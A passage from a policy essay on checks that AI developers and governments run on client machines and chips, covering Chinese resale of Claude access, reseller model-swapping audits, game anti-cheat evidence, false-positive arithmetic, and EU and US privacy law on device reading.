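American companies with data centres abroad would also be subject to the requirement, but they can lobby Congress and may have an easier way to comply. A US company could certify its own chips in Malaysia if it showed the department that it kept them under secure control. To do the same, a Malaysian company would first have to persuade the department that it was reliable. Otherwise, it would have to accept audits or pings.

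The Malaysian company could refuse to buy American chips, but as with Windows, this choice means little while the alternatives are much worse. The rule would also apply after the original sale, because it covers chips that change hands "within a foreign country". US law could therefore require a location check if the company sold its chips to another Malaysian company.

Foreign buyers could still have good reasons to accept the check. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States send more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. A Malaysian company might well prefer a tracked chip to no chip. But Huizenga's amendment only asks the department for any recommendations it may have on loosening export controls for tracked chips, so buyers would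 face the check immediately without any guarantee of looser controls.

Their governments may also want the check. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involves smuggled chips, and it has its own interest in keeping its ports from becoming a smuggling route. The amendment also requires the department to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict privacy laws and to be flexible where necessary, but Washington would still decide how flexible to be. The department must consult groups that include companies in the supply chain, which could cover some foreign buyers, but the amendment does not mention foreign governments.

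If the roles were reversed, with China making the best AI chips and requiring those in American data centres to report their location to Beijing, few Americans would accept the check just because China's legislature had approved it. Americans would want their own government to agree to it and to control what data left the country.

The United States could offer buyers' governments the same terms. A Malaysian regulator could run the landmark servers, hear complaints from companies whose chips failed the check, and tell Washington only which chips it could not account for. Malaysians could then hold their own government responsible. The United States would have to trust the regulator to report failures honestly, even those of an important local employer.

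## Whether the checks are needed and whether they work

A developer that wants to check its customers' machines has to defend four claims:

1. The harm depends on how customers deploy the software, for example whether they reach the model through a reseller.
2. The developer cannot see this from its own servers.
3. The check catches violators at a tolerable cost to everyone else.
4. Nothing less intrusive would do.

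The case fails if any of these is false. Commercial protection and safety also need separate cases. A company can measure and absorb lost subscription revenue, while help with a biological weapon could kill people who never used the product. A greater harm can justify more intrusion, but only if the check reduces that harm.

### Who sells and buys resold access

The transfer stations that resell Claude in China depend on several other trades. Qian's ChinaTalk article *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers for signing up, and programmers who read Anthropic's client code to learn when its detection methods have changed. The stations pool the accounts and switch between them before Anthropic flags them. Customers set their base URL to a station's address and usually pay 70 to 90% less than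 the official price.

Some of the discount comes from free trial credit, unused quota and company or university rates. An operator can also split one $200 Max plan among several customers, or use accounts paid for with stolen cards. Some operators reportedly supply a cheaper model than the customer ordered. Chinese developers also say that operators sell records of their customers' prompts and answers, which would make good training data, but Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, could not verify this. Qian relies on informal conversations and desk research and does not estimate the size of the market. Lawfare's account is so similar to Qian's that it adds little independent support.

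*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, identified 17 reseller services but tested only three, and none of the models tested was Claude. Qian cites the audit as covering 17 services. The researchers found the services by reading published code. Of 92 projects from two research conferences that used a language model over the internet, 21 had replaced the official base URL with a reseller's. A wider search found the same reseller URLs in the code of 187 papers.

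The researchers bought access to eight models from each of the three services. They tested all 24 by fingerprinting, which means sending each one prepared questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In the researchers' table, four of those 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A reseller has little reason to do this deliberately, so careless routing or errors in the test may explain some of these cases.

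In their best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly when accessed through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Qian presents this as evidence that resellers swap models. But the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, although the match was weak at one. Zhang and colleagues warn that a drop in performance does not by itself establish its cause.

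Resellers' customers therefore include researchers, students and programmers who may be getting less than they paid for. They would benefit from attestation in the other direction, where the server proves to the customer which model it runs.

### Whether deployment determines the harm

Deployment clearly matters for commercial protection. A plan priced for one programmer costs Anthropic more when ten people share it, and the company may receive no payment when someone uses a stolen card. Lost sales are a weaker argument. Anthropic refuses to sell to customers in China, so it loses no sale it was willing to make when a student in Shanghai buys from a reseller. But if the reseller avoided paying Anthropic, the company still has to pay for the computing.

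Anyone who runs a gateway can record every prompt and answer that passes through it and sell the records to a laboratory for distillation. The gateway receives the same text whether the customer uses the genuine Claude Code or an imitation, so a report on the base URL is relevant to this harm, while client attestation mostly isn't. Qian found collections of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 on the website Hugging Face with no clear source. These are evidence that somebody collects such material, but not that it came from a transfer station.

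Other kinds of misuse depend less on how the user connects. Instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous whether the person asked through a gateway or a direct connection. The gateway matters afterwards, when the developer wants to know who asked and to stop them from trying again. Qian points out that closing an account achieves little if the transfer station can replace it within hours.

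### What the developer's servers already show

Anthropic's servers receive the prompts, the time of each request, and the account that sent it. Anthropic is right that it cannot see who is behind a gateway, but it can still learn a lot from this data about how an account behaves.

The order of events in 2026 supports this. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts. The hidden marker did not appear in Claude Code until April, so Anthropic must have found those accounts without it. It may have missed others, since a company can count only the violators it detects.

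Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which looks for patterns across many accounts and conversations. According to Qian, Clio found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. Qian doubts that such a system would detect a dangerous project if someone split it into innocent-looking requests and sent them through different accounts.

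This is a gap in what Anthropic can see from its servers, but the marker would have done little to fill it. To connect the accounts, Anthropic would have needed to know that they shared the same gateway. The marker's three bits did not identify the gateway, so two accounts with the same marker could have belonged to unrelated people using different resellers. A check that reported the full address would have been more useful but also more intrusive.

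### What copy protection does for game sales

Anthropic has not published how many resellers its client checks caught. The closest measurements come from video games, where publishers have used similar checks for much longer.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied Denuvo, a copy protection program for PC games. According to heise online's *Games*, he examined 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Pirates cracked some games much sooner than others, and Volckmann found no feature, such as price or user ratings, that predicted the timing. He therefore treated it as random. If that is right, the games cracked early were otherwise similar to those cracked late, and piracy explains the difference in their sales.

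Games lost about 20% of their revenue if their copy protection was cracked in the first week and about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. If the protection lasted at least 12 weeks, piracy cost almost nothing. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average.

These are large effects, and the design is better than a simple comparison of pirated and unpirated games. But Volckmann estimated sales from Steam reviews and player counts, and since all 86 games had Denuvo, he could not measure how many people refused to buy a game because of it. He saw little reason to keep the protection for more than three months, partly because players dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

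### What anti-cheat software does to cheating

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared the software protecting 11 popular shooting games. They ran 14 tests, most of which imitated part of a cheat, such as altering the game's files or inserting code while the game ran. They ranked the games by what the software blocked and how severely it punished the attempt. They then collected cheat prices from 21 websites and, for 37 days, followed the pages where nine sites report whether their cheats are working.

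Games with stronger protection tended to have more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match), and their cheats tended to work less of the time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats.

| Game | Where its anti-cheat software runs | Strength, out of 11 | Average time cheats were working | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
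| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 1st | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2nd | 69.8% | 29 |
| Overwatch 2 | Outside the kernel | 6th | 73.8% | 10 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8th | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Outside the kernel | Joint 9th | 86.2% | 11 |
| Battlefield 1 | Outside the kernel | 11th | 98% | 3 |

The protection made cheating more expensive and less reliable but did not stop it. The researchers found cheats on sale for every game, and estimated that the 80 cheat sites they surveyed had between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month. They based this estimate on website traffic and the usual share of online shop visitors who buy something.

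Collins and colleagues studied a small sample of eleven games, relied on sellers' own reports of whether their cheats worked, and did not test detection on the game companies' servers. They also did not count cheaters, so they cannot say how many people the higher prices deterred.

Overwatch 2 is an exception. Its software runs outside the kernel, yet it ranked above that of two games whose software runs inside it. According to Collins and colleagues, the game bans players for lighter offences than other games do and requires a new phone number for each new account. Making bans harder to recover from can apparently make up in part for a less intrusive check, although it also makes a mistaken ban more serious.

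### How far the results apply to AI clients

An AI reseller is a more capable opponent than someone who buys a game cheat. Cheat sellers need a product that works on thousands of ordinary Windows computers, so Collins and colleagues assume that the player leaves Windows unaltered and has no access to the kernel. A reseller controls its own gateway and can rewrite every request. As with any proof that relies on software alone, one person who defeats the check can defeat it for everybody. To use invented figures, a $20,000 workaround spread across a reseller's 10,000 customers would add $2 to each customer's bill.

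An AI developer has a defence that a game publisher lacks. A cracked game can run without its publisher's help, but Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, and a reseller needs accounts that Anthropic can close. This makes detecting a reseller more valuable and gives the developer many ways to do it without checking the client.

Games also differ from AI subscriptions in when they earn money. Much of a game's revenue comes soon after release, so a protection that lasts three months can achieve most of its purpose. AI subscriptions bring in money every month, so a developer would need to keep renewing its check. It could do this through updates, since Claude Code went through about a hundred version numbers in the three months that it contained the marker. But resellers already have people looking for such changes.

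The result most likely to apply is that a good check raises violators' costs and interrupts their business. This may be enough to protect commercial interests, because resellers attract customers largely through low prices, though a discount of 70 to 90% means costs can rise a lot before customers leave. It does less for safety, because a laboratory that wants training data will pay more than a student looking for a bargain, and someone planning an attack may need access only once.

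### How many flagged customers are violators

A check can detect most resellers and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 1,000,000 clients in use, of which 5,000 belong to resellers. Its check catches 80% of the resellers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Later the resellers adapt, and the check catches only 20% of them.

| | Before resellers adapt | After resellers adapt |
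|---|---|---|
| Resellers flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Total flagged | 13,950 | 10,950 |
| Share of flagged clients that are resellers | 29% | 9% |

At first, 71% of the flagged clients belong to honest customers, because there are 199 honest clients for every reseller. When the resellers adapt, the check catches fewer of them but still flags just as many honest customers, who don't know about the check and have no reason to change their setup.

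The fingerprint test that Zhang and colleagues used shows how much this depends on the number of violators. On models whose identity they knew, the test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases, three times the rate in the example. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average, but they found 11 mismatches. A 3% error rate does little harm when violators are common, but it would flag almost 30,000 of 995,000 honest customers.

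If the developer wanted 90% of the flagged clients to be resellers, and still caught 4,000 of them, it could mistakenly flag only about 444 honest customers, or roughly one in 2,200. A developer can estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of flagged customers, but it would need to repeat this whenever the resellers changed their methods.

A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it also catches 80% of resellers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. About 3,200 resellers and 100 honest customers would then be flagged by both tests, so 97% of the accusations would be correct. But two tests often make the same mistake. A company gateway can produce an unusual server address and make many programmers appear to share one connection. If half of the 9,950 honest customers flagged by the first test failed the second for this reason,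 only 39% of the remaining accusations would be correct.

No developer should ban customers automatically based on a check like this one. It could use the result to decide which accounts to investigate or which customers to ask for an explanation. Even then, reviewing 13,950 cases at ten minutes each would take about 2,300 hours. Anthropic's mistaken bans in January 2026 and Microsoft's wrongful rejection of genuine Windows copies in 2007 are reminders that a developer's estimate of its own error rate can also be wrong.

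A developer might reasonably tolerate more false positives to prevent a catastrophe than to protect its revenue. But it can refuse to answer a dangerous request, which inconveniences an honest programmer very little. Closing the account of everyone with a suspicious server address would punish thousands of people who had asked nothing dangerous.

### Less intrusive means

*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) judges each kind of defence against game cheating by how well it detects cheats, how much it slows the game, how it affects privacy, and how well it scales. By the same standards, several alternatives to checking an AI client look promising, though most have privacy problems of their own.

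Anthropic could discourage some resale by changing its prices, without having to detect it. It could reduce its free trial credit, tighten its discounts, or narrow the gap between the price of a flat-price plan and the price of the same use by the token. Honest customers would get worse offers, but Anthropic wouldn't need to learn anything about them. These changes would do little to prevent distillation, since a well-funded laboratory can pay the full price.

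A developer can search on the server for accounts that run day and night, send nearly identical prompts, or share a payment card. Resellers cannot avoid this by editing the client, but they can spread their traffic over more accounts, which costs money. An honest company with automated jobs may also look suspicious. As with other checks, if violators are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged accounts are honest.

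Pattern detection can be more intrusive than reporting a machine's time zone if it involves reading what customers wrote. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains its models, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. A developer can limit the intrusion by starting with volume, timing and payment records and reading the text only when those records give it a reason to. Customers have already sent the developer that text, but they may not expect it to compare their text with other people's.

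Zhang and colleagues found 17 resellers without inspecting anybody's computer. A developer could find them in the same way, buy access as an ordinary customer, and send a distinctive request. When the request reached its servers, the developer would identify one of the accounts the reseller was using. This method reveals nothing about honest customers and produces very few false accusations.

It is slow, however, because each purchase may expose only one account in a large pool. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so a fixed list of reseller addresses, like the one in the marker, would soon be out of date. Eleven of the 17 were built on open-source gateway software that anyone can install, so a developer could not treat that software alone as a sign of resale.

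In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A company spokesman quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* said the company uses these checks alongside other detection systems. Qian describes several ways around such checks, including forged documents, fake video, and agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete them in person. In an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. A similar price would add little to the cost of an account that can serve many customers.

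Identity checks are also the most intrusive of these alternatives. A passport and a face reveal far more than three bits about a server address, and criminals who collect faces to pass the check can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts. Ansari adds that identity checks suit a few large customers with long computing jobs better than a stream of small requests sent by programs. But with identity checks, users know what they are handing over and can refuse. A developer could also check only customers who want unusually dangerous capabilities. Checking those customers for safety would be easier to justify than checking everyone to protect subscription revenue.

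**Contracts and audits.** A company that uses a gateway could register its address with the developer, promise not to resell access, and agree to an audit. These measures would not catch anonymous resellers, and Zhang and colleagues found that the operators of 15 of the 17 services had no verifiable identity. But registration could keep honest customers from being flagged for an unusual address. If it halved the number flagged in the example, from 9,950 to 4,975, resellers' share of flagged clients would rise from 29% to 45%. An auditor who reads staff prompts creates another privacy problem, so the audit should cover only the number of users and the volume of traffic unless there is evidence of abuse.

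These alternatives don't identify exactly who is behind an unregistered gateway, and neither does a client check if the reseller can alter its reports. To justify a check as commercial protection, a developer would need evidence that it still has substantial losses after changing its prices and investigating the resellers it can find. The developer has a stronger argument for learning the route requests take if its concern is distillation, because a gateway can collect training data from customers who behave normally. It would still have to show that the check finds gateways its other methods miss, and that the check keeps finding them once their operators know what to remove.

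## What the law requires

In the European Union, a company usually needs a user's consent before its software reads and reports information from the user's machine. US federal law has no such general rule. Instead, the FTC, the agency that settled with Sony BMG, acts against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly.

### The European rule on reading a device

Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002) is the reason websites show cookie banners, but it covers other software too. It bars anyone from storing information on a user's device, or accessing information already there, unless the user has consented after receiving clear information about the purpose. It allows two exceptions, one for access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication and one for access that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service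 the user has explicitly requested.

The rule applies to information of any kind, so it covers a user's time zone even if that doesn't identify anyone. The EU's highest court confirmed this in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a company that ran online lotteries.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained the scope of the rule in its Guidelines 2/2023. The EDPB (2024) adopted the final version on 7 October 2024, expanding on an older opinion about device fingerprinting (recognising a device by its combination of settings). In the Board's view, a company gains access to information when it takes active steps to obtain it, for example by supplying software that makes the device send the information back. It makes no difference how long the information has been on the device or who put it there.

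The Board also considers it access when software works something out on the device and sends only the result. A client that compares the time zone with a list and sends a single yes or no would therefore come under the rule, even though the time zone itself never leaves the device.

Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls this a very wide reading that may have unintended consequences. The worry is reasonable because almost every program that uses the internet reads something from the device and sends something out. The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation, and a court could disagree. But if the reading is right, most disputes over client checks will depend on what counts as "strictly necessary".

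The Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted those words in its *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption*. It judged necessity from the user's side, by whether the service the user asked for would stop working without the access. It accepted that a website may count failed logins without consent, since this protects the account the user is logging in to. A check that protects only the company's prices is much harder to fit into the exception.

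### When the information concerns a person

If the information relates to an identifiable person, the company must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or the company's "legitimate interest", which companies often choose for fraud prevention.

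The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, sets out three conditions. A company must meet all three, and must assess whether it does before it starts using the data.

1. The company, or someone else, has a lawful interest that it has stated clearly and that exists now. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026) gives the example of a newspaper that keeps former subscribers' details in case it ever launches a magazine. That interest is too speculative.
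2. The company needs the data for that interest. If it could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means, it fails this test. Data that is merely useful is not enough.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on the effect on them, what they could reasonably expect, and any safeguards.

The company must also tell people which interest it is pursuing, what it uses their data for, and how long it will keep the data. People can object to this use.

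If Article 5(3) requires a company to get consent before reading a setting, a legitimate interest in using the result does not replace that consent. A developer that wants to check clients for resale without consent must therefore show that the check is strictly necessary for the service, which is harder than showing a legitimate interest in stopping resellers.

### What the digital omnibus would change

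In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission wanted to move the rules on reading personal data from people's devices out of Article 5(3) and into the GDPR.

The EU's member states rejected that move. Their position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps Article 5(3) and adds to its exceptions. Rijo's *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (2026) lists the six permitted purposes: transmitting a communication, providing a service the user asked for, two kinds of audience measurement, technical security, and measuring advertisements matched to a page's content. The Commission had proposed allowing access "necessary" for a listed purpose. The member states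 changed this to "solely related to and strictly necessary for", and any later use of personal data must serve the same purpose.

Fraud prevention is not on the list. Technical security is, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes that exception as covering the security of the user's device, which would make it hard to justify a resale check on that ground. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, circulated in May, also mentioned the security of the service, but its explanation dealt with security updates. Users would have received notice of each update and been able to turn off automatic installation, so a secret check for resellers would have fitted that draft badly.

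The package also contains a provision on AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that companies that use or train AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data for it. noyb is campaigning against the provision, so it may be giving the broadest possible interpretation. An AI developer could try to argue that the provision covers a client check because catching resellers is part of running the model. Even if that argument succeeded, Article 5(3) would still govern how the check reads the device.

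Observers also disagree about whether the member states would change the definition of personal data. White reports that they kept the existing one, while noyb says they would regularly exclude pseudonyms such as user IDs. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a new article that could reconcile the two accounts. It would clarify that the same data can be personal for a company that can identify the people concerned, but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. An AI developer that stores the result of a check with a customer's account can identify the customer, so this change would help it very little.

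A change to the right of access could matter more to people whom a check wrongly flags. Under the GDPR, they can ask a company what data it holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study of how the Commission's proposals would have affected earlier disputes. In one, Uber drivers used access requests to get information about the systems that managed their work, and an Amsterdam court upheld their claims in 2023. According to the study, companies could refuse such requests under the proposals by saying the person only wants evidence for a dispute. In the member states' version, Lewis Silkin explains, a company could treat a request as excessive if the person showed an "abusive intention", for example by sending many identical requests to cause harm.

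None of this was law by early December 2026. Parliament was still working on its position, which is expected in February according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. Until those negotiations finish, the existing Article 5(3) applies.

### Sears and Lenovo

The FTC's power comes from a 1914 law that now prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

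**Sears.** In 2007 and early 2008, Sears Holdings Management Corporation, which ran the Sears and Kmart websites, invited some visitors to join an online community. It paid those who joined $10 to keep "research software" on their computers for at least a month. The invitation said the software would confidentially track their online browsing.

According to the FTC's 2009 complaint, the software recorded much more than most people would call "browsing". It monitored shopping baskets, bank statements, prescription records and library loans, even over encrypted connections, and recorded the sender, recipient, subject and size of web-based emails. Sears had disclosed all this in a licence agreement, shown in a box that displayed ten lines at a time, but customers had to scroll to about line 75 to reach the description.

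The FTC said Sears had deceived customers by failing to disclose the software's tracking where they would notice it, though it did not accuse the company of lying in the licence. The settlement imposed no fine, but it required Sears to stop collecting data through the installed software and destroy what it had gathered. Before offering any tracking software in future, Sears had to get express consent and explain what the program would record and who would receive the data. This explanation had to appear on a separate screen before the licence.

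From August 2014, Lenovo sold hundreds of thousands of laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by Superfish. When a customer moved the cursor over a product picture on a shopping site, the program showed advertisements for similar products.

VisualDiscovery had to read encrypted web pages to do this. Normally, a browser confirms that it has reached the right website by checking a certificate from an authority it trusts. VisualDiscovery added itself to the laptop's list of trusted authorities and placed itself between the browser and the website. It decrypted and inspected each page, then passed the page on with a certificate it had made, which the browser accepted.

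The program did not properly check the websites' own certificates, so browsers stopped warning customers about false ones. Every laptop also had the same private key, protected by an easily guessed password. An attacker who extracted the key from one laptop could impersonate websites to the owners of all the others.

In 2017 the FTC charged that Lenovo had deceived customers by not disclosing what the program did. It also charged that Lenovo had acted unfairly by preinstalling software that intercepted customers' traffic without adequate notice or informed consent, and by leaving the laptops poorly secured. The FTC acknowledged that Superfish had received only limited information, such as the addresses of the sites people visited, but objected that the program could reach passwords, medical details and payment data. Under the settlement, Lenovo must get customers' express consent before preinstalling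 software of this kind, and must run a security programme for preinstalled software, with outside assessments, for 20 years. Lenovo disputed the allegations. It also paid $3.5 million to 32 states that had brought their own claims.

Sears could have avoided the charge against it by giving clear notice and getting consent. If Lenovo had done the same, it would probably have faced only the charge over poor security. Customers cannot reasonably protect themselves from a security hole they don't know how to find, even if they agreed to the program that creates it. The FTC could therefore object to a badly built check in an AI client that can read files and run commands, even if the developer announced the check and it reported almost nothing.

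### Protection for people who find hidden checks

Regulators often learn about such software from independent researchers, who may take a legal risk by examining it. Since 2000, Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, has forbidden people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so a researcher who decrypts one to see what it reports may break the law even without making an unlawful copy.

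According to the EFF, Halderman delayed publishing flaws he had found in Sony BMG's copy protection for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about this law. Customers kept using the discs in the meantime.

Section 1201 contains some permanent exceptions. One allows security testing with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Another allows users to disable a program's ability to collect personally identifying information about their online activities if the program gives no conspicuous notice of the collection and no way to prevent it. This privacy exception permits only what is needed to find and disable the collection. It may not cover a report that identifies nobody, such as one on whether a computer uses a particular time zone.

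Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions. The current ones, adopted in October 2024, include one for good-faith security research on software. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

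The exemption covers research into security flaws, and a secret report to the developer may not count as a security flaw. Researchers often cannot tell whether it does until they have examined the software. In the same rulemaking round, the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over access to their services, not from section 1201.

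A researcher who qualifies for the security exemption can still breach a contract or violate computer crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy does not stop companies from suing. The temporary exemptions also do not allow researchers to distribute circumvention tools, which makes it harder for others to repeat their work. A developer can also close the researcher's account.

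Section 1201 matters less if the code is readable. Reading minified code, such as the code in which developers found the Claude Code marker, doesn't require bypassing an access control. Encrypting the client would hide the check and give the client's developer a stronger claim under section 1201 against anyone who examined it.

### An invented client

Suppose a company called Tarn sells an AI coding assistant in the EU and the United States. The assistant's client reads the computer's time zone and the server address set in the client. If the address is not Tarn's own, the client adds two digits to each request. The first is 1 if the address is on a list of suspected resellers, and the second is 1 if the time zone belongs to a region where Tarn does not sell. Tarn stores the digits with the customer's account for 90 days, and its staff investigate accounts with requests where both digits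 are 1.

On the EDPB's interpretation, Tarn's client reads the device, because it takes two settings from the machine and reports a result based on them. If the client made the comparison but sent nothing, Tarn would have a much better argument that it had gained no access.

**Is reading this data necessary for the service?** The client needs the server address to know where to send requests, and may need the time zone to tell the model the date. Tarn can read both without consent for those purposes. Checking for resale is a separate purpose, and the assistant would answer just as well without it. Tarn could argue that it cannot keep the service running if resellers overload it with accounts opened on stolen cards, but it would need evidence that honest customers lose service because of resale. The argument would be stronger if the check protected customers directly, for example by detecting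 that someone else was using their account.

If Tarn does need consent, the check loses much of its value, because resellers will refuse and the people who agree will mostly be honest. Tarn could refuse to serve anyone who declines, but EU law requires consent to be freely given, and regulators are suspicious when a company makes consent a condition of a service that doesn't need the data.

The digits are personal data if Tarn stores them beside a freelancer's name and email address. They may not be if Tarn immediately adds them to a weekly total and discards the individual results. If Tarn instead gives a university a list of results without account names, the list could be personal data for Tarn but not for the university, following the reasoning that Lewis Silkin describes. Tarn would still have to tell its customers about the transfer.

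**Does Tarn have a legitimate interest?** Stopping resellers who already operate is a real and present interest. Whether the client check is necessary depends on Tarn's other methods. Suppose Tarn can find 750 of 1,000 resellers from its server records alone. If adding the check finds no more, it is unnecessary. If the records reveal only 700 and the check raises the total to 750, the records are not "just as effective", and Tarn may pass the necessity test. But if the check also flags 9,000 honest customers, that is 180 for each extra reseller, and Tarn has to defend that figure when it weighs its interests against those customers' interests.

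The balance also depends on the consequences for the customer. Asking a flagged customer for an explanation is a small burden, but closing a freelancer's account could leave them without work. If Tarn let software close accounts without human review, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could also apply. Uber drivers have challenged such decisions after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and deactivated their accounts.

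**What did Tarn tell its customers?** The table gives the likely answers, assuming that the digits are personal data and that the check needs consent in the EU.

| Disclosure | Consent in the EU | GDPR duty to inform | Deception in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screen at installation, and customers can decline | Probably valid | Probably met | Unlikely |
| Public notice that explains the purpose but keeps the reseller list secret; no way to decline | Not obtained | Probably met | Unlikely |
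| Line 75 of the licence | Probably invalid | Doubtful | Possible, as in Sears, if the check would matter to customers |
| None, and Tarn's website says that customers can turn off all reporting | Not obtained | Not met | Strong case, because the statement is false |

A notice can therefore satisfy the duty to inform without revealing to resellers which addresses Tarn looks for. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the check was unfair, since two digits do little harm by themselves. Wrongly closed accounts or a security hole in the client would be better evidence of substantial injury.

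A real case would also depend on facts that outsiders rarely have, such as what the company's servers stored and for how long.

### Lawful checks and legitimate ones

Under these rules, clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that someone has accepted a check. Sears' customers had clicked, and had even been paid, but the FTC still thought they had not been told enough. Anyone judging whether users have good reason to accept a check therefore also has to ask whether they were told enough about it.

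The settlements give less guidance on what a company may collect after disclosing it. Sears could have offered the same software again, and still collected bank statements, if it had shown users a prominent notice and a button to consent. The Sony BMG order likewise allowed copy protection if the company disclosed it. Both settlements were negotiated, so no court decided whether the FTC was right, and they bind only the companies that signed them.

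European law goes further, because it requires that a company need the data. But the company first assesses this need itself and does not have to publish its assessment. If nobody complains or investigates, a poor assessment may never be noticed.

The law can also change when the software does not. If the EU added fraud prevention to the purposes that need no consent, a check like Tarn's could become lawful while still putting the same two digits in each request from a customer in Lisbon. Europeans could at least hold their representatives responsible for that decision, whereas foreign buyers affected by the US Chip Security Act have no representatives in Congress.

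## What surveys and experiments say people accept

There appears to be no published study of whether users of an AI product would let its developer run an attestation check on their computers. Researchers have asked similar questions about phone scanning, exam monitoring, anti-cheat software, and Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Their results give some idea of what affects people's willingness to accept a check.

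### The purpose of the check

Apple's plan to scan iPhones for abuse images led researchers in Bonn to survey 1,062 members of the German public online about such software (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023, *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning*). The sample matched the population fairly well, though it had too few people over 80.

Each participant read six scenarios in which the manufacturer's software searched for signs of crime. The scenarios varied in whether the software searched pictures or text messages, whether it searched the device or the owner's online storage, and whether the police or a company such as Apple or Google investigated anything suspicious. For each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would approve of the search as a way to fight each of five crimes.

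| Crime | Average approval | Odds ratio, compared with drug use |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% | 11.57 |
| Terrorism | 61.2% | 7.86 |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% | 3.14 |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% | 1.42 |
| Drug use | 33.3% | 1 |

The odds of approval are the chance that someone approves divided by the chance that they don't. An odds ratio of 11.57 means that someone with an even chance of approving a search for drug use (odds of 1) has a 92% chance of approving the same search for child abuse (odds of 11.57). Approval in the whole sample rose less steeply, partly because 80 people always approved and 114 always disapproved, whatever the scenario.

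The other details had smaller effects. Someone with an even chance of approving an investigation by a company would have a 65% chance of approving one by the police (an odds ratio of 1.87). Searches of people's own devices, which critics of Apple's plan had objected to, were about as acceptable as searches of online storage (an odds ratio of 1.06 in favour of the device). However, the scenarios did not mention that people can avoid a search of their online storage by turning it off.

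Geierhaas and colleagues also tested whether arguments changed people's minds. Before the scenarios, one group read a warning about mass surveillance, wrongful suspicion and the danger that the list of crimes would grow. Another group read that scanning could solve or prevent serious crimes, and a third read neither. Approval was 48% in the first group, 50% in the second and 51% in the third, and the differences were not statistically significant.

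Many people who approved of searches had apparently weighed the risk of misuse and accepted it for the sake of the victims. Of the 848 people who approved of at least one search, 54.6% worried that someone might misuse the technology, and only about 18% did not. People who trusted companies were more likely to approve of investigations by companies, but the correlation was modest (0.262).

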